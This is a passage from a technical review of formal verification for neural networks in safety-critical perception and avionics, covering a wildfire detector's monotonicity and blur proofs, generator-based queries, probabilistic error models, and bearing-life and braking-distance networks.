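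For the wildfire system, a proof about the classifier therefore does not cover fires that the candidate network does not pass on or crops badly. In the blur query, the fire is always somewhere in the central pixel of the crop. If the candidate network centres the crop one pixel too far to the left, the image lies outside the verified region, even though the classifier receives the whole fire. The engineer could cover errors of one pixel in any direction by inserting the patch in nine positions instead of one, which takes nine queries per background. Covering poor alignment of the earlier frame would need a similar extension.

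### Joining an image generator to a perception network

The surrogate turns physical parameters into a small patch, while an image generator turns them into a whole picture. With a generator, engineers can state requirements about scenes too complex for a planting formula. The generator is a network trained to produce images from a few numbers, such as the distance and angle of a road marking. When it is joined to the perception network, a solver can search over distances and angles instead of pixels.

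Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied this to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They collected 10,000 images in a driving simulator and reduced each to 16 by 16 black and white pixels. From these, they trained a generator with two inputs, the distance $d$ and the car's angle θ to the line. They trained the perception network separately on the same images. Together the two networks have only about 8,600 parameters. The requirement was that the estimate always be within 0.25 metres of the true distance:

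$$|P(G(d, \theta)) - d| < 0.25,$$

where $G$ is the generator and $P$ the perception network.

Serrano and colleagues divided the region into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians, and ran a separate query for each. The solver proved the requirement in 218 cells, found violations in 56 and could not decide the other 126. The queries took 208 hours, with up to five running at once. The resulting map shows where the network fails. Violations occurred near the marker when the car pointed one way and about three metres from it when the car pointed the other way.

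Another experiment used a third input, learned from the data, to control a break in the painted line. Even with a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres, the solver verified only 89 of 242 cells and found violations in 88. The solving times come from a general-purpose solver from 2020, so they are a poor guide to what current tools could do with networks of this size.

Serrano and colleagues describe their guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", their term for the generator. This condition is a more serious limitation than the surrogate's error in the wildfire project. The manufacturer's blur function gives the exact patch for any parameters, so an engineer can in principle limit the surrogate's error everywhere. A generator learns from photographs or simulated pictures, and for most distances and angles there is no picture to check its output against. If it draws the line in the wrong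 place, the solver may report a violation even though the perception network's output was correct for the image. Worse, a proof may cover only images that are cleaner than real ones. Training both networks on the same pictures adds the risk that neither has seen certain kinds of scene.

Several of the competition's benchmarks join networks in this or a related way. Ladner and colleagues give these sizes for 2026:

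| Benchmark | Joined parts | Inputs | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | image generator, discriminator | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 |
| LinearizeNN | image generator, taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 |
| Distribution shift | image generator, digit classifier | 792 | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 |
| LSNC-ReLU | controller, drone model, stability function | 6 | 275 | 80 |
| cersyve | safety certificate, controller, model of the controlled system | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 |
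| ml4acopf | power-flow predictor, constraint check | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 |

In cGAN, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead of the camera, and four other inputs control the surroundings. The discriminator, which was trained to tell generated images from real ones, also estimates the distance. The solver checks whether this estimate stays close to the generator's input distance. Because the two networks were trained together, they could be consistent with each other and both be wrong about real distances.

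LinearizeNN comes closer to a complete system. Its generator takes an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line, the aircraft's heading and two numbers for variation in the surroundings, and produces the camera image that the controller uses to steer. The distribution-shift benchmark slants a handwritten digit and checks that the classifier still recognises it. This benchmark has 792 inputs, but 784 are the pixels of the digit, which is fixed, so apparently only eight vary.

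LSNC-ReLU makes the same substitution as the wildfire project. It uses a small ReLU network, trained to imitate a drone's motion, so that the solver does not have to handle trigonometric functions. A stability proof therefore applies to the network, and extending it to the drone requires a bound on how far the network's predictions can differ from the drone's actual motion.

Current tools can settle some queries about joined networks. α,β-CROWN left 209 queries undecided in the whole regular track, 31 of them in the certified-training and traffic-sign benchmarks. At most 178 undecided queries were therefore in the six benchmarks in the table, so it settled at least 136 of their 314 queries, and probably many more.

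### Cutting a large network near its output

Joining a generator to a perception network makes the verification problem larger, so it doesn't help if the perception network is already too big for a solver. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) instead verifies only the last layers. Its example is an Audi network that reads a camera image and computes the next point for a self-driving car to steer towards and the car's orientation there. One requirement was that the network never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

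The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer near the output and discard everything before it. The values of that layer become the inputs of the query.
2. Train a small additional network, which the paper calls a characterizer, to decide from those values whether the road bends to the right. People label the training images.
3. Run the training images through the full network and record the range of every value in the chosen layer. These ranges define the region of the query.
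4. Have the solver look for values in the region for which the characterizer reports a right-hand bend and the remaining layers suggest steering far to the left.

The recorded ranges might miss values that occur on the road, so the car needs a monitor that compares the layer's values with the ranges during driving. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 on the training images and it now outputs 0.8, the monitor raises a warning because the proof does not cover the current image.

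Separate ranges were too loose in some cases, for the same reason they are too loose at a join. Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons each range from −1 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 in the data, these differences rule out one neuron being 1 while the other is −1. The monitor must also check these differences.

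With images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, the solver proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend, provided the monitor raises no warning and the characterizer is correct. It could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on such a bend, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the network is the reason. They do not report the network's size or the solving times, so the study does not show how far the method scales.

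The weak point is the characterizer. If it fails to recognise a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image, and the monitor may not detect the miss. Cheng and colleagues propose estimating the probability γ of such a miss and claiming the property only with probability 1 − γ. For some conditions, they could not train a useful characterizer. The one for traffic in the next lane did little better than chance. They think this is because the last layers keep only the information that the network needs for its output, which may not include traffic in the next lane.

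There is little reason to cut the wildfire classifier after its last pooling step, although this would leave 64 inputs and 16,897 of its 92,481 parameters. Planting describes the images exactly, and a cut would replace that description with ranges from a sample.

### Contracts between components

If a step such as cropping does not fit into the query, an engineer can verify the parts separately and connect the results using contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its input and what it must then guarantee about its output. If every component meets its contract and each guarantee implies the next component's assumption, the final guarantee holds for every input that satisfies the first assumption.

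In the two-pixel example, a useful contract would require the centre and the neighbour to add up to at least 0.9. The blur component meets this requirement because the sum is always 1, and the requirement is enough to ensure that the toy classifier scores above 0.8. A contract that gives only the separate range of each pixel would not be enough to prove this. Most of the work in writing a contract is choosing which relations to include.

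For the wildfire system, one contract could require the candidate network to pass every fire of at least intensity $I_0$ to the classifier, in a crop with the fire in the central pixel. The classifier's contract would be blur-tolerant detection, and together the two contracts imply an alert. The competition's YOLO benchmark suggests a way to check the candidate network without modelling the crop. YOLO is an object detector that outputs many possible boxes. Ladner and colleagues explain that the property applies to these raw outputs and requires at least one box to still identify the object with enough confidence. Similarly, a query could place a fire in a full frame and require at least one of the candidate network's outputs near the fire to stay above its own threshold. The ordinary code that turns those outputs into crops would still need a separate check.

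Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that contracts give no measure of safety when a component breaks its contract. A candidate network that misses one fire in a million fails in the same way as one that misses half.

### Probabilistic models of perception errors

The remaining option is to accept that perception makes mistakes and calculate how often they lead to an accident. Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network with 24 layers that estimates an aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centre line and its heading. They do not analyse the network's weights at all. They divide the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a finite number of states and count how often the network gives each estimate $y$ when the true state is $s$. The controller and the aircraft's motion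 then determine the next state, so the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y\ \text{leading to}\ s'} \frac{\text{number of estimates } y \text{ in state } s}{\text{number of images in state } s}.$$

These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program can compute how likely the aircraft is to stray too far from the centre line.

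The result depends heavily on which images go into the count. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore built a separate model for each and combined them in sequences of 20 time steps. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9, these are the worst-case probabilities of an error:

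| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 0.030 |
| bright | dark | 0.323 |
| dark | bright | 0.368 |
| dark | dark | 0.551 |
| mixed at every step | mixed at every step | 0.307 |

The last row pools all the images, as if the light changed at random from one step to the next. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A similar study of a simulated model racing car found an error probability of 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns.

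The calculation is fast even though TaxiNet is large. Preparing the models took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 361 seconds for the racing car. For longer journeys, there is also a simple limit. If each stretch has an error probability of at most ε from any permitted start, and the aircraft is again within the permitted conditions at the end of an error-free stretch, then $k$ stretches have an error probability of at most

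$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k.$$

With ε = 0.03 and ten stretches, this is about 0.26.

The model assumes that errors at successive steps are independent once the state is known, but a camera that misreads a shadow will probably misread it again a moment later. It also assumes that the counted frequencies are the true probabilities.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address the problem with frequencies by replacing each probability with an interval. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in 180 of 200 images taken from 30 to 35 metres away. The observed rate is 0.9, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.94. The true rate also varies within those five metres, so Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen the interval at each end by how much the curve changes over that distance.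 If the curve changes by 0.05, the interval becomes 0.80 to 0.99. A program then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop for any values within the intervals.

They tested this on automatic braking in a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11. They built the model from 181,000 images taken on 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. In 500 further runs, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. The model's interval contained the observed crash rate for every choice of distance range, whereas an earlier method without confidence intervals never did.

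The mathematical guarantee holds only if the curve captures how much the detection rate varies within each range. Cleaveland and colleagues report that it largely did in their experiments and leave the theory to later work. The model also assumes that detection depends on distance and not on speed, since the approaches were much slower than the test runs.

A model of this kind would suit the wildfire system's candidate network. The developers could insert fires into full recorded frames and count how often the network crops them correctly at each intensity. If it did so for 970 of 1,000 fires, the confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 0.96 to 0.98. On backgrounds where a solver has proved the classifier's blur-tolerant detection, the classifier would add no misses within the proved ranges of blur and intensity, so the same interval would apply to the two networks together.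 The developers would need new counts and new proofs for flights over other terrain.

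## Results on the wildfire detector

The project's 2022 report, *veriFIRE*, described the consistency requirement and early attempts to verify it, but gave no results. Refaeli and colleagues published the first results in June 2026. They used the α,β-CROWN solver to check two properties of the 92,481-parameter classifier, anchored monotonicity and detection under blur. They ran one query per property for each of 2,011 recorded infrared backgrounds, with each query as a separate job on a computing cluster.

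| | Anchored monotonicity | Detection under blur |
|---|---|---|
| Varying parameters | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware per query | 1 CPU, 64 GB of memory | 1 GPU, 64 GB of memory |
| Proven (UNSAT) | 1,134 (56.39%) | 548 (27.25%) |
| Violated (SAT) | 877 (43.61%) | 212 (10.54%) |
| Timeout | 0 | 1,251 (62.21%) |
| Average time for a proof | 236.8 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a violation | 211.6 seconds | 43.5 seconds |

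The percentages for blur are recalculations, because Refaeli and colleagues give only the counts.

### When the fire gets stronger

Each monotonicity query checked whether any fire between the baseline strength and twice that strength scores lower than the baseline fire. The solver answered all 2,011 queries, each within five minutes and in 226 seconds on average. Refaeli and colleagues emphasise that every query was solved, but solving a query only means determining whether the property holds, and in 877 cases the classifier violated it.

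Pairwise monotonicity and the formal definition without an upper limit on strength are both stricter, so they fail on at least the same 877 backgrounds.

In a violation, the system reports the baseline fire but misses the stronger one only if the score falls from τ or above to below τ. Refaeli and colleagues do not report in how many of the 877 cases this happens.

Comparing the scores of the 877 counterexamples with τ would give only part of the answer. The solver stops at the first violation it finds, which may not be the lowest score in the range, so even when a counterexample scores above τ, the score could still fall below τ at another strength. To rule this out, the engineer would have to rerun the query with τ in place of the baseline score. On the 1,134 backgrounds where the property was proven, every fire up to twice the baseline sets off an alert if the baseline fire does, but the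 published figures do not show how many of the baseline fires reach τ.

Some of the violations could also be too small to matter, since rounding can decide the result for fires only slightly stronger than the baseline. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues used a separate category for such borderline cases, where a counterexample's recomputed output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001. The tool that reports the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise another tool that reported a proof. Refaeli and colleagues do not give the size of the violations, so it is unclear how many of the 877 would fall into such a category.

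Each proof covers only one background and one fire pattern, so the 56.39% figure describes only this collection, and predicting results on other scenes requires statistical inference. If the backgrounds were independent random samples of the scenes the aircraft encounters, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all such scenes would run from about 54.2% to 58.6%. But crops from the same flight tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

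The running times are oddly uniform. No query took more than 300 seconds and the average was 226, so more than 60% of the queries must have taken at least 100 seconds. On average, queries that ended in a violation took only 25 seconds less than those that ended in a proof. Refaeli and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra work of certifying the whole range of strengths. If that work added only 25 seconds, the solver probably spent most of its time on steps that every query needs, such as loading the network, searching for a violation and computing the first bounds on a single CPU. If so, a GPU might shorten the queries considerably.

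The full set of monotonicity queries took about 126 CPU-hours. The developers could rerun it in under two hours on 100 processors, so it is practical to repeat the check after each retraining.

### When the blur varies

In the blur queries, the solver searched for a permitted position, blur width and intensity at which a fire scores below τ. The 212 violations it found are more serious than the monotonicity violations because in each case the classifier would not report a fire that is within the specified conditions, provided that the surrogate network's patch is accurate enough.

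The random tests that the developers used to choose the minimum intensity $I_0$ measure how often the classifier misses a fire, while a solver needs only one miss to refute the property. The 212 violations therefore do not contradict those tests, and they do not mean that the system misses 10.54% of fires.

The solver took an average of 43.5 seconds to find each of these 212 violations, or about two and a half GPU-hours in total. At most 15 of them can have taken longer than ten minutes, so a run with a limit of ten minutes per query would have found at least 197.

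The proofs took much longer, averaging 8,014 seconds, or about two hours and 14 minutes. That is more than half the four-hour limit, and at least 40% of the proofs must have taken over an hour. Because so many ran this long, a higher limit would probably have produced more proofs, but Refaeli and colleagues do not publish the distribution of times needed to estimate how many.

The solver found few violations after the first ten minutes, but this is weak evidence that most of the 1,251 undecided queries concern true properties. A violation that the initial search misses can remain hidden for hours, as the planted violations in the competition's SoundnessBench were designed to do. The published outcomes are consistent with anywhere from 10.5% to 72.7% of the backgrounds violating the property. Extrapolating from the decided queries, 72% of which were proofs, is also unsafe because the solver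 may decide true and false properties at different rates.

The totals also do not show whether any background passed both checks. The 1,134 proofs for monotonicity and 548 for blur add up to 1,682, which is fewer than the 2,011 backgrounds, so the two groups could have no background in common.

### Two problems in the reported blur figures

Refaeli and colleagues give two different numbers of blur queries. They describe a subset of 1,698 backgrounds in the setup but report results for 2,011 queries, which matches the sum of the three outcomes. The published average running time of 2,188 seconds also fits the larger number, because the decided queries took about 4.40 million seconds in total. Dividing that total by 1,698 would give 2,592 seconds. The figure of 1,698 may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment.

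If only 1,698 queries ran and the extra 313 outcomes were all timeouts, the solver would have proven 32% of the queries, refuted 12% and left 55% undecided. Most would still be undecided, so the discrepancy doesn't change the main finding.

The average itself is more misleading. Refaeli and colleagues present 2,188 seconds, or about 36 minutes, as the average solving time over all queries. The figure comes out only if each of the 1,251 timeouts counts as zero seconds while still counting as a query:

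$$\frac{212 \times 43.50 + 548 \times 8013.98 + 1251 \times 0}{2011} \approx 2188.$$

By this method, the average would fall if the solver timed out more often. If each timeout instead counts as the full four hours, or 14,400 seconds, the average is

$$\frac{212 \times 43.50 + 548 \times 8013.98 + 1251 \times 14400}{2011} \approx 11{,}146,$$

which is about three hours and six minutes. For the 760 decided queries alone, the average is 5,791 seconds. The following totals are recalculations on the same assumption that every timeout used its full four hours:

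| Outcome | Queries | GPU-hours | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | 212 | 3 | less than 0.1% |
| Proven | 548 | 1,220 | 20% |
| Timeout | 1,251 | 5,004 | 80% |
| All | 2,011 | 6,226 | 100% |

An estimate for a similar project based on the published average would be about 1,200 GPU-hours, but the project would need more than five times as many. For comparison, the time limits for all 3,373 queries in the competition's regular track total 132 hours per tool, according to Ladner and colleagues. The wildfire project would need more than two and a half days to repeat the blur queries on 100 GPUs.

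### Why the blur queries were harder

Refaeli and colleagues conclude from the gap that the difficulty of a query depends on the number of dimensions and the structure of the property as well as on the classifier. This is plausible, but their experiments cannot show how much each factor contributes, because the two sets of queries differ in several ways at once:

- The blur queries vary four parameters and the monotonicity queries one.
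- They contain the surrogate network, whereas the monotonicity queries add only a linear layer.
- They compare the score with τ instead of with the baseline score. If the lowest score in the region is barely above τ, the solver needs very tight bounds to prove the property.
- Their intensity range is confidential and may be much wider than the doubling in the monotonicity queries.
- They ran on a GPU instead of a CPU.

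A blur proof took about 34 times as long as a monotonicity proof, excluding all queries that timed out. The blur queries ran on a GPU, which normally speeds up this kind of solver, so the hardware cannot explain why they were slower.

With more parameters, the solver may have to split the region into more pieces, and it also has to select which dimension to split. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the solver, explains that splits along different dimensions can improve the bound by very different amounts. α,β-CROWN therefore estimates which dimension matters most before it splits. A monotonicity query has only one dimension, so the solver can't split the wrong one, but in a blur query it might split the range of positions many times when the loose bounds come from the range of intensities.

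However, four parameters and a joined network do not always make a query hard. The detailed results from Ladner and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN settled 312 of the 314 queries in the six competition benchmarks with joined networks. Some of these have about as many inputs as the blur queries, and the cGAN networks are also much larger than the wildfire network:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries settled | Average time limit |
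|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 | 17 minutes |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 | 15 minutes |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 | 27 seconds |
| Wildfire, blur | 4 | 111,002 | 760 of 2,011 | 4 hours |

The comparison has limits. The cGAN proposers restricted each input to a small range, and each LinearizeNN query covers only the part of the input space where one linear model applies. The wildfire queries cover the whole pixel, the full range of manufacturing differences and every permitted intensity at once. Competition teams may also tune their tools to the benchmarks. Still, the results suggest that the size of the region and the distance between the lowest score and τ matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

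Training may also matter. On the competition's image classifiers with certified training, α,β-CROWN left at most 14.3% of queries undecided after 1,000 seconds, even though thousands of input values could vary in each query. However, each value could change only slightly.

Smaller experiments could separate the causes. The developers could first fix the position and blur width and vary only the intensity, from $I_0$ to $2I_0$, on the same hardware as before. This needs no surrogate, so the query would have the same structure as a monotonicity query except for the comparison with τ. They could then produce the same patches with the surrogate to measure its effect. After that, they could widen the intensity range and finally let the position and blur width vary, adding one at a time. The step at which timeouts become common would show what makes the full query hard.

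### What the project concludes

Refaeli and colleagues regard the results as a valuable milestone for industry but do not think verification is ready for the standard development process. Their main concern is whether it will scale to industrial models, which are often larger than this classifier. They already use the violations to find backgrounds and fire patterns that cause failures and to guide retraining.

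The paper is less consistent about timeouts. In one passage, it treats them mainly as a reason to adjust the verification, for example by narrowing the region or changing the solver's settings. In another, it states that unresolved queries expose weak areas of the model. The results support only the first reading. A query may time out because the classifier behaves badly on that background, or because the bounds are loose even though the classifier detects every fire there.

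The researchers plan to examine the undecided samples for features of the image or network that prevent a proof, which could help tell these cases apart. They also plan to verify the surrogate network, design classifiers that are easier to verify, and extend the checks to more operating conditions.

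## Results on aircraft and medical monitoring networks

Other projects have checked requirements similar to the wildfire detector's on networks that take sensor signals or a few physical quantities as input. These checks need no planting formula.

| Network | Inputs | Consistency requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of a bearing | sensor signals over a time window | more degradation must not lengthen the estimate |
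| Braking distance | physical quantities and settings, such as the state of the brakes | worse brakes must not shorten the estimate |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | five physical quantities | an output must move in one direction as an input grows |
| Blood glucose | recent glucose readings and insulin doses | more insulin must not raise the prediction |

The kind of input strongly affects how much an engineer can prove about a network. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, argued that developers could already aim for the strictest level of aviation assurance with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. He excluded image networks, which he considered the hardest to verify because they are large and their requirements are difficult to state.

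A network with few inputs can also be tested on a dense grid of values. At 100 values per input, a network with two inputs needs 10,000 tests and one with five needs 10 billion, which is many but still feasible for a small network.

### Remaining useful life

Remaining useful life is how long a component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, can keep operating. Airlines can use an estimate of it to replace parts based on their condition instead of on a fixed schedule. If the estimate is too long, the part may fail in service, and if it is too short, the airline throws away a good part.

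Collins Aerospace trained convolutional networks to estimate a component's remaining life from the readings of several sensors at successive moments. One of these networks was the practical example in ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff use the result on the ground.

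Write $r(x)$ for the estimate from a window of readings $x$. The project and the related benchmark cover these kinds of property:

- **Stability.** Small changes in the readings must not change the estimate by more than a set amount.
- **Robustness.** Cofer uses this word for behaviour near the edge of the conditions for which the system was designed. The benchmark uses it for changes around a given window of readings, which Cofer would call stability.
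- **Monotonicity.** If the readings move towards more degradation, from $x$ to $x'$, then $r(x') \le r(x)$.
- **If-then properties.** If the readings lie within certain ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range. For example, if a wear indicator is close to its failure level, the estimate must be below 50 hours.

Monotonicity sounds simpler than the fire requirement because the readings themselves measure degradation. However, the engineer still has to decide which readings in the window should rise. Suppose an invented estimator uses an earlier wear reading $c_1$ and the latest one $c_2$, and takes both the current wear and its recent growth into account:

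$$r = 100 - 10\,c_2 - 20\,(c_2 - c_1).$$

For $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the estimate is 60 hours. If only the earlier reading rises to 1.5, the estimate correctly lengthens to 70 hours, because the bearing has reached the same wear more slowly. If both readings rise by 0.5, the estimate correctly falls to 55 hours. A requirement that the estimate never lengthen when any single reading rises would reject a good estimator, because a stronger earlier signal can be a good sign, as with the wildfire classifier's earlier frame.

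*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) also uses monotonicity in a second sense, for the sequence of values that a single indicator takes within the window. If bearing wear cannot reverse, a window in which the indicator falls does not describe a real bearing, and a violation on that window has no practical meaning. An engineer can exclude such windows from the query's region with linear conditions such as $c_1 \le c_2$, provided that sensor noise does not sometimes make real readings fall.

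Kirov and colleagues wanted to verify properties for all possible readings, but they reduced these global properties to local ones at the points of the test dataset. This leaves the same gap as the wildfire project's list of recorded backgrounds. They did not bound how closely the local checks approximate the global property, leaving that to future work. Until someone provides such a bound, the share of test points that pass describes only the dataset.

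The method combines abstract interpretation, which computes limits on the estimate over a whole region, with simulation, which searches for violations. A modern solver starts the same way, then splits the region.

Kirov and colleagues concluded from their numerical results that the approach was applicable. In its summary of the project, EASA agreed that formal methods could provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but added that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks and high-dimensional inputs.

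### The remaining-life benchmark in 2026

Collins also turned the problem into a competition benchmark with three networks, which differ in number of filters and input window size. The networks contain only convolutions, ordinary layers and ReLUs. A script generates the local queries around randomly chosen test points. The robustness queries change between 2 and 16 input values by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity queries shift the input by 5% to 20%. Because each monotonicity query starts from a given point, it resembles the anchored version of the fire requirement. The difficulty of the if-then queries depends on the width of their ranges.

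The remaining-life benchmark has been in use since 2022. The established tools Marabou and nnenum did not enter it that year, according to the lists of each tool's benchmarks in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). In 2026, nnenum was one of seven tools that settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 violations. It settled fewer than half of the queries across the regular track, so the remaining-life queries are easy by current standards.

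Among the other entrants, CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 violations, while SobolBox, which samples points across the region, found all 17 violations but proved only one property. Together they would have settled every query, which supports Kirov and colleagues' decision to combine two methods.

The competition's totals combine all kinds of property, so the number of monotonicity failures is unclear. A violation may also mean only that the permitted change was very large. If 16 readings are each allowed to change by 40%, a large change in the estimate could be the correct response. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the solvers than about the estimator's safety.

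The benchmark's queries also had to be reasonably easy from the start, because the rules that Müller and colleagues describe capped the total time limit for all queries in a benchmark at six hours. For 62 queries, that is an average of less than six minutes each, compared with four hours for each of the wildfire project's blur queries.

### Braking distance

An aircraft needs an estimate of its braking distance to warn its crew that it is likely to run off the end of the runway. Airbus (2022) describes training a small network to provide this estimate. The developers sample inputs, compute the distance for each with a reference model, and train the network to reproduce the results. The network is a surrogate, like the wildfire project's blur network.

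Airbus treats overestimating the distance as the safer error because it may cause an unnecessary warning, whereas an underestimate may leave the crew unaware that the runway is too short.

Monotonicity can help to prove that the network always overestimates. Suppose the network $r$ and the reference model $R$ both give longer distances at higher landing speeds. For any speed $v$ between 120 and 125 knots,

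$$r(v) \ge r(120) \quad \text{and} \quad R(v) \le R(125).$$

If the network estimates 1,500 metres at 120 knots and the reference model gives 1,480 metres at 125 knots, the network overestimates at every speed in between. These two calculations cover the whole range, and the solver does not need to handle the reference model's formulas. The argument does not apply to projects without a reference model, such as the wildfire detector.

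Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists "partial input monotony" among the requirements for surrogate models. "Partial" means that the requirement applies only to some of the inputs. She also gives a form of local stability that allows each output $f_i$ to vary between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ while the inputs change by up to 5%:

$$g(Z; X) = \max_i \max\big(f_i(Z) - u_i(X),\ l_i(X) - f_i(Z)\big).$$

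Here $X$ is the original input and $Z$ is a changed one. The property holds if $g$ is never positive. For example, if the estimate is allowed to vary between 1,400 and 1,600 metres and a changed input gives 1,620, then $g = 20$, a violation by 20 metres. Combining both limits into one number lets a solver look for the worst case in a single search.

### How much of the input space violates the requirement

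In the doctoral thesis *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, written at Airbus and the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT, Vidot (2022) computes lower and upper bounds on the share of a network's input space where monotonicity fails. Vidot calls this share the non-monotonic space coverage and applies the method to a braking-distance network. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the bounds can distinguish a network that violates monotonicity on a tiny part of its inputs from one that violates it almost everywhere.

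The analysis uses a mixed-integer program and works in rounds:

1. Divide the input space into cells.
2. In each cell, let the solver look for a point where monotonicity fails. If there is none, the property holds throughout the cell.
3. Let the solver also look for a point where it holds. If there is none, the property fails throughout the cell.
4. Split the cells that contain both kinds of point and check the pieces again.

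The cells where the property fails everywhere give the lower limit, and adding the undecided cells gives the upper limit. The engineer can stop after any round and still have a valid result.

An invented example shows how the limits close in. Let $v$ be the landing speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the estimate with worn brakes minus the estimate with good brakes is $v - 0.3$, in hundreds of metres. The difference should never be negative, so the requirement fails for speeds below 0.3, or on 30% of the range. Halving the undecided cell in each round gives these limits:

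| Round | Fails throughout | Undecided | Share where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 to 0.5 | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 25% to 50% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 25% to 37.5% |
| 4 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 25% to 31.3% |
| 5 | 0 to 0.2813 | 0.2813 to 0.3125 | 28.1% to 31.3% |

Mixed-integer programs suit this problem because some of the network's inputs are discrete settings. Each of the four brakes can be in one of several states, with none in between. Integer variables represent these states exactly, whereas a gradient search would move through intermediate states that do not exist.

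The method depends on having few inputs. With one input, a single undecided cell surrounds the point where the property starts to fail. When there are $n$ inputs, a surface separates the region where the property holds from the region where it fails, and after $k$ rounds of halving every side, roughly $2^{k(n-1)}$ undecided cells may lie along it. That is about a million cells for five inputs and five rounds. The method is infeasible for an image of 1,250 pixels unless the engineer replaces the pixels with a physical parameter, as planting does.

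In the toy classifier with weight 1.2, fires stronger than about 1.86 score below the baseline, so anchored monotonicity fails for about 14% of strengths between 1 and 2. This share is easy to compute for a planted fire, and computing it for each of the 877 backgrounds with violations would show which ones fail over a narrow band of strengths and which over most of the range. An engineer would also need to know how far the score falls, which the share does not measure.

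The share of the input space where a requirement fails also differs from the share of landings affected. In the invented example, the requirement fails on 30% of the speed range, but if only 1% of landings happen at such low speeds, the fault affects few flights. A fault in a small part of the input space can also affect many landings if those conditions are common. To estimate how many landings a fault affects, the engineer has to weight the cells by how often the aircraft encounters them.

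More recent work on these networks uses other proof methods. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial talk at Airbus, uses the same application to compare several ways of bounding a network's behaviour. "Hypersafety" in the title refers to hyperproperties such as monotonicity.

### Collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks show how much solvers have improved on small inputs. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons and takes five physical quantities as input. It computes a score for each of five possible turn advisories, and the aircraft receives the advisory with the lowest score. When researchers first checked these networks in 2017, the time per query ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 standard queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN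 typically needed about two seconds for a proof.

The 2026 competition added a benchmark of 50 queries on monotonicity in these networks. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, each found violations in all 50, and CORA found violations in 47. No tool proved any of the properties. The difficulty of solving the queries is clearly not the reason, because the networks are small and have five inputs.

The organisers had not yet published a description of the benchmark when they reported the results, so it is unclear which inputs and outputs the queries compare. This matters because monotonicity would be the wrong requirement for some outputs. As an intruder moves away, the best advice may change from a strong turn to a weak turn and then to no turn. The number for the weak turn should therefore fall and then rise, so a network that violates monotonicity there is behaving correctly.

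Some non-monotonic behaviour in these networks does look like a fault, such as the switch to a strong turn and back that Sotoudeh and Thakur found. But we can learn little from 50 violations in 50 queries about how common or serious such faults are. A measure like Vidot's would be more informative, and it might be feasible because the networks have only five inputs.

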